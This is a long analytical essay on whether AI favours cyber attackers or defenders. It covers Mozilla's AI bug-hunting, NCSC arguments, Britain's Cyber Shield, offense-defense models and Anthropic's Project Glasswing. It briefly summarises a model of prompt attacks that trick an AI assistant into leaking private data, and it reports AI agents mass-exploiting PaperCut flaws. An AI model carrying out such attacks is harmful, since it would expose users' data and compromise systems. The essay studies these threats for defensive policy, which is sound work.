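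The logs also contain evidence about older defenses. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's "sandbox," which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, by altering basic objects in the browser's code. Mozilla had responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. The AI tried many times to escape the same way and failed. A good design can therefore resist a strong model even if nobody has found every flaw.

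Firefox is better evidence of a working defense than the competition, because the browser normally updates itself and fixes reach users quickly. But the number of fixes doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. Nobody knows how many of the 271 bugs attackers would have found, and Mozilla doesn't normally test whether a bug would work in a real attack. An attacker also usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all." That is plausible for software that doesn't change, but Firefox changes constantly, and Mozilla says it has not yet found all of the browser's bugs.

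Neither case measures how well AI detects intrusions or helps organizations recover from them. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, AI has historically benefited defenders by letting them respond to new threats on a large scale, but increasingly autonomous models could shift the balance toward attackers.

### Why defenders may gain less

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's NCSC, argued for this view in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He begins with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's argument that attackers get a clear signal of success, because the malicious program either contacts its owner or doesn't. AI agents do well at such tasks, since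 they can keep trying until something works. A defender who changes a setting and sees no attack the next day can't tell whether the change stopped one or nobody tried.

Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, but a defender works on systems that other people are using. A bad patch could disconnect every employee who works from home, and a new firewall rule could stop a company from taking orders. Someone has to approve such changes and take responsibility for them. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

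The argument is strongest for actions on live networks and weaker for fixing code. Mozilla's system had a clear signal of success, because a test either triggered the bug or didn't. The AI could also fail thousands of times without disturbing any users. Developers still had to judge whether a patch did what they wanted. AI will probably help defenders find flaws sooner than it helps them decide whether to shut down part of a hospital's network.

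#### Slow patching

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Lohn argues that installing patches has historically taken much longer than writing them, so AI could help more by testing updates than by producing them faster. Administrators delay updates because an update can require a restart or break other software. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines. Infrastructure operators have even more reason to be careful, because a power station or water plant may run the same equipment for decades, with few chances to shut it down for maintenance.

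AI adds to the pressure on administrators by increasing the number of flaws they need to patch. Installing updates faster leaves less time to test each one, but waiting gives attackers longer to use the flaws.

An invented example shows how much installation matters. Suppose AI finds 90% of the flaws that attackers would otherwise use, 80% of the patches for them work, and 40% of computers install the patches in time.

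*share of possible attacks blocked = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 ≈ 29%*

If AI found every flaw, the share would rise only to 32%. If 80% of computers installed the patches in time, it would rise to 58%.

A patch can even increase the risk for people who don't install it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw it fixed, and AI speeds up that work too. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after AISI published its December results, the NCSC advised organizations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours. Few organizations can patch that quickly today. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

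#### Organizations with weak security

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) includes that survey figure and uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those with old software, few security staff and slow updates. The survey also found that only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

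These organizations may have been reasonable to spend little on security while there were too few skilled criminals to attack most of them. Murphy and Stone expect cheaper AI attacks to end that protection, and they expect many companies to invest only after suffering serious damage. A company also rarely pays for all the harm a breach does to its customers, so it may spend too little even if it understands the risk. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* gave a similar warning in November 2026, saying that buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed.

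AI may increase the advantage that larger organizations already have. An article in Lawfare argues that they have more network data for AI to learn from, so AI should help attackers least against the biggest targets and could even calm cyber conflict between states. The article's evidence runs only to early 2025, before AI agents could break into a hardened network unaided, but the point about data is still a reason to expect the gap between large and small organizations to widen. A wider gap would matter for severe harm because, as Lohn notes, small organizations run much of the critical infrastructure and can give attackers a way into larger ones.

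### What defenders can do that attackers can't

Defenders normally have access to their own code, settings and network records, while an outside attacker has to discover how a system works. Defenders can also run powerful AI on their own computers for as long as they like. An intruder who does the same on the victim's machines, or sends large amounts of data elsewhere for analysis, risks being noticed. Defenders can also have AI attack a copy of their network, which gives them the clear signal of success that Chismon says they lack on live systems.

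This advantage depends on defenders using the knowledge available to them. In 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that network owners know which technologies they meant to use, while the agency knew which ones were actually there. An organization that doesn't know what equipment it owns can't ask AI to protect all of it. But AI can help take an inventory, which may be one of its most valuable uses in a neglected network.

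Defenders can also fix a flaw for everyone at once. An attacker who discovers a Firefox bug has to use it against one victim after another, while Mozilla can remove it from all updated copies with a single release. Cloud companies repair their own servers, so their customers may not have to install anything. Defenders also share what they learn about attacks. Attackers can share their tools too, but each time they risk showing defenders what to look for.

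These replies are convincing for software that one organization maintains and updates automatically. They are much less convincing for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches, or for an employee who reuses one weak password everywhere. AI may therefore move the balance toward defense in browsers and large cloud services and toward offense in small organizations and old infrastructure, and a single average for "cyber defense" would hide both changes.

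Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, and Martin wrote in September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet have the strongest models, which Anthropic at first limited to selected organizations under Project Glasswing.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC and Britain's technology department plan to extend AI defense to organizations that could not build it themselves. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes the project, which the NCSC first announced in April 2026. "Red" agents would search networks for weaknesses, as human testers do now, and "blue" agents would contain intrusions and fix the weaknesses. Network owners, government bodies or regulators would set limits on the agents, which could sometimes act without a person approving each step.

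Agents in different organizations would share what they learned. If one discovered an attack on a hospital, for example, others could look for the same signs elsewhere. The plan also includes automatic scans of important parts of the British internet, as well as national measures such as blocking known malicious websites. The NCSC wants to begin with government and critical sectors, then move to systems that companies could sell more widely.

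Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledges "significant delivery challenges." Security specialists told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep many organizations from responding at machine speed, and that public bodies might be unable to afford the system. One asked what would happen to a national scanner's findings if nobody had time to deal with them. Another said many breaches come from weak passwords and bad settings rather than sophisticated attacks.

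Some parts of the plan look much easier than others. Blocking a known malicious website is simple and easy to reverse, and since 2017 the NCSC has offered public bodies a service that does this. Letting an agent change a power company's network is far riskier. Chismon recommends judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those measures, an agent could safely disconnect one office laptop long before it could do the same to a control room. Chismon advises organizations to start with uses such as summarizing reports on new threats, and to keep improving their security by ordinary means while researchers work on the harder uses.

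### A checklist for defensive AI

A defensive tool makes attempts less likely to succeed, or less damaging, only once people use it effectively. These questions help determine whether an existing tool has been deployed as a defense.

| Question | A tool exists | A defense is deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Where has it worked? | In a competition or simulation | On systems that people rely on |
| Who checked the patch? | Automatic tests | Someone who knows the code |
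| Who has the patch? | The developer has released it | Most of the affected machines run it |
| How fast is it? | AI writes a patch in minutes | Users install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw |
| What follows an alert? | The system records it | A person or authorized agent acts in time, even at night |
| What if the AI makes a mistake? | Nobody has planned for it | Staff can reverse the action, and someone is accountable |
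| Who can use it? | Companies with expert staff | Small and badly funded organizations too |
| What has improved? | The number of flaws found | Fewer attacks succeed, or they do less damage |

The answers will vary by type of target, so an analyst should go through the list separately for cloud services, hospitals and water companies. A hospital might install every patch within a day but have nobody to read alerts at night. The analyst could then count AI's help in fixing flaws but not its help in noticing intrusions.

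## Combining attack and defense in a model

The value of what AI adds to attackers depends on what defenders can already do, and vice versa, so an analyst can't find the net effect by subtracting one side's gain from the other's. For example, if attackers and defenders both become twice as good at finding software flaws, break-ins may become easier or harder, depending on how many flaws there are and how many the defender has already fixed. An analyst can use a simple model to work out when each happens.

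### Contest success functions

A contest success function is a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what the attacker and the defender each invest:

*expected success = F(A, D)*

Here *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* is the defender's. Success can be a yes-or-no outcome or a quantity, such as the number of computers disabled. Investment can be measured in money or in capability, such as the number of flaws a team can find in a month. Capability is more convenient for judging AI's effect, since a tool that lets a team find twice as many flaws counts as doubling the team's investment.

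Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use this function to define two measures of the balance. The "ratio for success" starts from a chosen level of success and compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would get the attacker there:

*ratio for success = D / (smallest A that gives the chosen success)*

A larger number means an easier attack. (Glaser and Kaufmann put the attacker's cost in the numerator, so a larger number in their ratio means a harder attack.) The other measure, "success from a ratio," is the attacker's expected success for a fixed ratio of the two sides' investments. If the defender invests *R* times as much as the attacker, the expected success is *F*(*D*/*R*, *D*).

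Both measures can change as investment grows, even if both sides increase their spending in the same proportion, which earlier definitions often overlooked. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat $1 million of defense, $6 million will not necessarily defeat $2 million. For example, a wall along half a border does little against an invader who can go around it, while a wall along the whole border may stop the invasion. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army came through Belgium.

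### Flaws that only the attacker knows

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker then finds *A* flaws, or all *N* if *A* is larger than *N*, which mathematicians write as min(*N*, *A*). The defender finds min(*N*, *D*) and fixes them. Because the two sides search independently, the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker finds is simply the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying the attacker's finds by that share gives

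*expected flaws known only to the attacker = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

The table shows the results for ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected flaws known only to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

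This rise and fall is called offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, and more effort on both sides mostly helps the attacker. At high levels, the defender has found most of the flaws, so most of what the attacker finds no longer works. The turning point comes when the defender has found half of the flaws.

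The ratio for success follows the same pattern. The attacker needs an effort of 1.25 to expect one usable flaw against a defender's effort of 2, an effort of 2 against 5, and an effort of 5 against 8. More defense always increases the effort the attacker needs. But three extra units of defense add only 0.75 to that effort before the turning point and 3 after it, so a defender who stops halfway has done only the least productive part of the work.

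Better AI counts as more effort in this model. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that technology can create a new kind of conflict, change what a given investment achieves, or increase how much both sides invest. They argue that analysts have neglected increases in investment, which matter especially for software because an extra copy of a program costs so little. They expected automated searches for software flaws to favor attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal.

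The expected number of flaws measures success well for criminals who can use each flaw against different victims, but an attacker who needs only one way into one target cares about the chance of having at least one flaw. If each side finds exactly as many flaws as the table shows, that chance is 90% at an effort of 1, more than 99% at 5 and still 98% at 8. It falls to zero only when the defender has found all ten flaws. If the attack requires three separate flaws, the chance peaks at 50% and reaches zero at an effort of 8, because the defender has then left only two. Software that forces an intruder to combine several flaws, as Firefox usually does, therefore becomes safe well before its developers have found every flaw.

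Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion shows a similar pattern. The attacker can concentrate its forces, while the defender has to spread its own along the border. Suppose there are ten crossing points with room for one division each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has one division, the equivalent of 0.8 divisions gets through. With two or three divisions each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do.

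Four conditions together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. First, full coverage of a route stops attacks along it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every route. Third, lower levels of investment leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it gets through on one.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor works half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through. On average, 2.5 missiles get through out of ten and 25 out of a hundred, so equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker. The defender could reverse this only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords,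 looks similar, because a filter that stops a fixed share of messages lets more through as the volume grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, terrorism and attacks with pathogens to future work.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

#### A limited stock of flaws

Defenders benefit from more effort on both sides only if they can find a large share of the flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, raising each side's effort from 10 to 20 increases the flaws known only to the attacker from 9.9 to 19.6. A very large stock of flaws therefore favors offense at any realistic level of effort. Murphy and Stone conclude that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find about 6% of a stockpile of zero days within a year, which suggests that defenders were then far from finding most flaws.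 Mozilla's experience in 2026 shows that AI has since greatly increased the search effort for at least one browser.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick an assistant into leaking private data. It proves that a defender will eventually block every attack in a finite set, however large, if each remaining attack always has at least some minimum chance of being discovered in each round of testing, the defender fixes whatever it discovers, and later updates don't undo the fixes. If that minimum chance is *ε*, the probability that at least one of *N* attacks still works after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*.

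With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round of testing, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remains. With 10,000 attacks, it takes about 1,220 rounds. Having ten times as many attacks increases the number of rounds by less than a quarter, whereas halving the chance of finding each one doubles it. The comparison between 1,000 and 10,000 attacks assumes that testing expands with the system, so that the chance of finding each attack stays at 1% per round.

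#### No new flaws

Developers add flaws whenever they write new code, which shifts the balance toward offense. Suppose they add five a month, and the defender fixes a third of the open flaws each month. The number of open flaws settles at 15, since a third of 15 is five. If AI lets developers write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the number rises to 30. If AI also doubles the share of flaws the defender fixes, the number stays at 15. Murphy and Stone cite Lohn's prediction that AI will give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones.

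In Majumdar and Chavan's version for a system that keeps growing, the defender eventually blocks each attack, but others may always be open. An organization can therefore remain at risk if its attackers need only one opening. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect automation to favor defense decisively only if defenders find most of the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

#### Immediate fixes

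In the vulnerability model, a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, users can remain exposed for months after a patch comes out. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which hundreds of AI agents attacked recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Delays favor offense because even a defender who has found every flaw can suffer attacks.

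Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model software attack and defense as a race. The attacker has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, then wait for users to install it. The attacker can also study the released patch to learn what it fixed. Giving both sides the same, more capable AI model doesn't help the defender and can leave the defender worse off, because the attacker still has fewer steps and AI doesn't make users install patches any faster. The paper's capability figures come from a panel of language models rather than from measurements, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

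Cosandal and colleagues model patching as a queue. The defender takes time to find each flaw, then writes patches one at a time. Meanwhile, attackers who know about a flaw attract others to it. The expected number of times attackers exploit a flaw before a patch arrives is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's rate of discovery and its spare capacity for patching.

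In their starting example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for spare patching capacity, and the expected number of exploits per flaw is 34. AI then doubles the rates at which flaws attract attackers and at which the defender finds and patches flaws. Attacker growth rises to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and spare patching capacity to 1.20. Spare patching capacity still exceeds attacker growth, but discovery no longer does. Most flaws still attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay hidden for a long time attract so many that the expected number of exploits per flaw has no upper limit.

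That result depends on what AI speeds up. The example assumes that AI doesn't change the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and then moves on. If AI doubled that rate too, the same formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. The example therefore shows that equal improvement can favor offense, but it isn't a forecast. A more robust result is that a defender who divides a fixed total capacity between discovery and patching does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. If the patching queue is already full, using AI to find thousands of flaws is mostly wasted effort.

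Contests between AI agents are more encouraging. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes competitions in which agents had to protect their own systems while breaking into others. When a defense counted only if the system kept working, the success rates of attack and defense showed no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers, but it doesn't prove the two sides were equal, and the competitors did not have to persuade anyone else to install their patches.

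#### Independent searches

If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the attacker knows of fewer that the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side finds five. On average, the attacker has 2.5 flaws the defender doesn't know about if the searches are independent, and none if they overlap completely. If the attacker looks only where the defender hasn't, it has five. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human researchers do, which would favor defense. This is plausible if both sides use the same few AI models.

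Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps defenders much less when patches are slow. If both find a flaw on the same day, the attacker can use it until the patch reaches the victim. Companies often keep a flaw secret while they write a patch, but this gives little protection if attackers' AI is likely to find the flaw anyway.

#### Equal growth in effort

If there are ten flaws and each side has an effort of 5, doubling only the attacker's effort raises the expected number of flaws known only to the attacker from 2.5 to 5. Doubling the defender's effort reduces that number to zero, whether or not the attacker's effort also doubles. An AI tool that would favor defense if both sides had it can therefore favor offense if only the attacker has it.

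### When better AI on both sides favors defense

The vulnerability model covers defenders who can permanently remove a weakness, but many defenders can only watch for attacks, or have to decide whether to trust a message or a program. The table compares four simplified cases in which both sides get much better AI.

| What the defender does | Example | Side favored | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugs holes | Patching a browser | Defense | The holes run out |
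| Watches holes | Monitoring old machines that nobody can patch | Offense | There are more holes than the defender can watch |
| Verifies items | Testing whether a program steals data | Defense | A perfect test would catch every bad program |
| Examines items | Judging by its style whether an email is really from the boss | Offense | A perfect forgery looks exactly like the real thing |

Whether the defender can plug holes or only watch them can make a large difference. Suppose there are ten holes, each side knows about four, and the defender has enough staff to watch three. The attacker then expects to know 2.8 unwatched holes. If AI shows both sides all ten, that number rises to seven. If the defender could plug every hole it knew about, the attacker's expected number of usable holes would instead fall from 2.4 to zero. When the defender can only watch, AI favors the attacker only as long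 as the defender can't watch every hole, so AI that could reliably monitor all ten would reverse the result.

Verifying and examining rely on evidence in different places. A good enough test can find out whether a program steals data, because that depends on what the program does. But an email's wording can't prove that it came from the boss, so better AI can improve a forgery until no reader, human or machine, can detect it.

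Defenders can sometimes move from a losing case to a winning one. For example, a company can replace an old machine instead of monitoring it, and staff can confirm a payment by calling a known number instead of studying the email. The most useful question about a new defensive AI tool may be whether it lets people make such a switch or only makes them somewhat better at a task that AI will make harder.

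### When both sides choose how much to invest

Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out. Two models from 2026 add such responses.

#### Attackers who adapt to the defense

In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, AI helps attackers in two ways. It makes their attacks stronger, and it makes the defender's AI less effective, because attackers adapt to the defenses they encounter. The chance of a breach is

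*q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))*

where *q₀* is the chance when neither side uses AI, *h* is how much AI multiplies the strength of attacks, *d* is the defender's investment in AI, *δ* is how effective that investment is, and *s* is the defender's capacity to use information about attacks.

If the chance is 20% without AI, defensive AI with *δds* = 3 would reduce it to about 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles *h*, the chance rises to 11%. If it also halves *δ*, the chance rises to 17%, so the defender loses most of the benefit but is still better off than without AI. An attacker gains more from learning to evade defensive AI when the defender relies on it more.

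Bono then considers a defender with many possible points of entry, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. In the most pessimistic version, a fixed capacity to investigate warnings is divided equally among *N* points. The ratio of what the first unit of offensive AI achieves to what the first unit of defensive AI achieves is

*R₀ = αN / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))*

Here *α* is the effect of the first unit of offensive AI, *δ₀* is the effectiveness of defensive AI before attackers adapt, and *γ* measures how much a warning at one point of entry helps protect the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A ratio below 1 favors defense. If the ratio is 0.5 with one point of entry, then with ten points it is 5 when *γ* is 0, 0.9 when *γ* is 0.5, and 0.5 when *γ* is 1.

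This supports plans such as Britain's Cyber Shield, in which agents would share warnings between organizations. But the model treats all points of entry as alike, takes the level of sharing as given, and leaves out the cost of sharing. Even with complete sharing, the chance of at least one breach rises with the number of points of entry, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that breaches are rare.

Bono also argues, without deriving it from the model, that organizations will spend too much on private defenses, which partly just divert attackers to other victims, and too little on sharing information that would protect everyone. The claim about private defenses applies best to criminals who can choose among many victims, because a state that wants to disrupt one particular power company will not be diverted to another.

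#### Attackers who give up

Majumdar and Chavan ask how much defense makes an attack not worth attempting. The defender first chooses how quickly to find flaws (*m*) and how quickly to end a break-in (*μ*). The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. It is not worth searching at all if

*m × μ ≥ vr / c*

where *v* is the value of access per unit of time, *r* is the attacker's search speed and *c* is the cost of searching.

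In their illustrative figures, *m* and *μ* are both 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so the attacker searches and has a 50% chance of breaking in. Doubling both defensive rates would deter the attacker completely. If AI doubles the attacker's search speed, the right-hand side rises to 8. A defender who then doubles only the speed of finding flaws keeps the chance of a break-in at 50%, while one who doubles both rates reduces it to 29%. In this model, equal improvement favors defense only if defenders get faster at recovering as well as at finding flaws.

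Complete deterrence may cost more than it saves. With the same starting figures and fairly expensive defenses, Majumdar and Chavan find that the cheapest overall plan is to cut the chance of a break-in from one-half to one-third and accept the remaining risk. The calculation includes only the defender's own losses, so a company following it would spend too little on defense if a break-in also harmed the public.

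The model assumes that attackers can see how good the defense is and that access becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. It fits a spy fairly well but is less suitable for someone who wants to cause a single dramatic failure, since repairing the system afterward takes away little of that attacker's reward. Fast recovery would still limit the damage, but it would deter such an attacker less than the formula implies.

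### Objections to the concept

Some critics argue that there is no single offense-defense balance. Specifying the aim, the kind of attack and the actors only partly answers this objection, because improving one balance can worsen another. If a bank becomes harder to rob, criminals may target a hospital instead. A country that feels safe behind its defenses may become more willing to attack, so rivals can find even a purely defensive system, such as missile defense, threatening. An analyst who adds up improvements without considering how attackers will respond could count a diverted attack as a prevented one.

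A second objection is that strategy and politics matter more than technology. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, describe how Germany in 1940 grouped nearly all its tanks in fast, independent divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among slower infantry. Germany's way of using tanks favored attack. Geography matters too. Napoleon's armies could feed themselves from the farms of central Europe but needed long supply columns in Russia, which made Russia much harder to invade.

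Bressler and colleagues respond by defining the balance broadly, to include everything that affects an attacker's chance of winning except the quantity of arms. This makes the concept more realistic but less useful for prediction. If the balance includes doctrine, geography and morale, we can't tell which way it will move just from knowing that a technology has improved. The same applies to AI in cybersecurity, where the effect of a patching tool depends on managers, budgets and users. Politics can also prevent an attack without changing the balance, as when two states settle a dispute.

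The third objection is that a shift toward offense isn't always bad. In Bressler and colleagues' model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They are best off when defense has a large advantage, because peace then requires little spending. As offense gains ground, they must spend more to deter each other. They are worst off when offense has an intermediate advantage, because peace requires heavy spending and any war is long and destructive. When offense has an extreme advantage, war is likely but short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. Japan's century of civil war ended this way, when new weapons and better organization allowed a few leaders to conquer and unify the country.

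The paper warns against reading this as a case for offensive weapons, because governments have often expected a quick victory and ended up with years of slaughter. The result also depends on the loser disappearing as an independent power and on counting the winner's gains as a benefit. A state that expects to lose would be unlikely to see the outcome as an improvement.

### What this leaves for crime and terrorism

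The third objection has little force when applied to crime. A successful extortion gang doesn't unify the country and bring peace, and its success attracts imitators. Hospitals and water companies aren't deciding whether to attack the gang first, so the mutual fear that drives arms races between states is mostly absent. The objection does apply to crime in one respect, because security can be expensive even when no attacks occur. If a society has to spend twice as much to keep its networks safe, the extra spending is a loss that a count of successful attacks leaves out.

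The objection about strategy and politics limits how much of the judgment the model can cover. A contest success function mainly describes one factor in the chain, the share of attempts that succeed. It is little help in estimating how many people want to attack, or how many the police arrest first. Those earlier factors matter more for an ordinary terrorist attack, because there are too many crowded places to protect. Guards at one station may send the attacker to another, as in the case of watching holes. More effort on both sides won't necessarily bring the defender to saturation, and prevention depends more on tips and informants.

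The model is most useful for a particular piece of software or a well-defined network, if an analyst can estimate what share of the flaws the defender has found. Two independent searches can provide that estimate, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose two teams search the same program independently, one finds 50 flaws and the other finds 40, and 20 of them are the same. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all flaws, which implies a total of about 100. Together the teams have found 70, so if developers fix those and add few new ones, more effort on both sides should favor defense. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws and overestimate their coverage, so it is better to compare searches by different AI models,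 or by an AI model and human experts.

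## Allowing for who gets the capability first

A new AI capability reaches some people months or years before others. A model that would favor defense once everyone had it can still lead to a lot of damage if attackers get it first, or if defenders get it first but do little with it. The balance between attack and defense over the next two years can therefore differ from the long-run balance, and an analyst needs to assess both.

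The vulnerability formula shows how much the order matters. Suppose again that a system has ten flaws. If the attacker's effort is 5 and the defender's is 1, the attacker can expect to find 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If the efforts are swapped, the attacker can expect to find only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The table assumes that AI raises a side's effort from 1 to 5 and that both sides eventually search well enough to find all ten flaws.

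| Stage | Flaws known only to attackers, if attackers get AI first | The same, if defenders get AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One side has it | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Both sides have it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both sides find everything | 0 | 0 |

Both columns end at zero, so in this example the order makes no difference in the long run. Before then it makes a large difference, and the harm depends on how long each stage lasts. Defenders who go first but then stop increasing their effort are worse off once attackers catch up (2.5) than they were before AI (0.9). If they keep searching and reach an effort of 8 by the time attackers reach 5, the number is 1.0 instead. A head start helps mainly because the flaws defenders fix during it stay fixed.

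### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain in theory why well-funded developers usually go first and why others follow. Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing. For example, training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In symbols,

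*performance = f(investment, time)*

where performance rises with both. If we hold performance constant, the investment it requires falls over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. If we hold investment constant, performance rises, which they call the performance effect. The advance that lets a small company match last year's best model also lets the richest developers build a better one. Large investors therefore reach a dangerous capability first, smaller companies reach it later, and individuals reach it last, by which time the leaders have moved on.

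The simplest version of the argument assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, in which case capabilities would spread slowly. The paper cites estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, and that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years. At those rates, the cost of training a $100 million model would take more than three and a half years to fall to $1 million. Attackers rarely have to wait that long, because a developer may publish a model's parameters or a spy may steal them.

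The leaders' advantage helps defense when their model can find a weakness and somebody repairs it before weaker models can exploit it. The adaptation window is the time available for this. However, the developer has the advantage, not the hospital that needs protection. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not build defensive tools on their own, so governments may have to pay them.

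The advantage fades if useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements barely mattered and everyone else could catch up. If every model could find all the flaws in a certain program, the best-funded developer would find no more than a criminal would. The leader could still run more copies of its model, but the outcome would depend mostly on whether the task favors attack or defense when both sides are equally capable. For flaws that defenders can patch, a ceiling may be good, since the situation resembles the last row of the table.

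A lead also doesn't help much against harm that a stronger model cannot undo. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a protein model, for which even a somewhat better model may not easily find a cure. Some cyberattacks also cause irreversible harm. Better AI can restore a hospital's computers, but it can't make medical records private again once criminals have copied them.

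### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations through Project Glasswing. It announced the model on April 7 but did not release it to the public, arguing that attackers could exploit it. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

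These companies maintain software that billions of people use, so one repair can protect many people. But *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, pointed out that the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, appeared to be missing from the first group. Their products run power grids and water plants. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They got access eight weeks after the first group, so they had less time to prepare.

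Access was also less reliable than the plan implied. In June the Trump administration shut down access to a successor, Mythos 5, and then allowed Anthropic to restore it for a limited group of approved organizations (Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026)). A restriction meant to keep a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. By August Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool that gives customers a list of flaws and suggested patches but no direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

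#### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Epoch AI, an outside research group, tracked 21 major organizations and found that they published about 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as their 2025 baseline, and about 3.6 times as many in May.

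Fixing flaws was much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Part of the gap arose because many of the reports were recent and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days.

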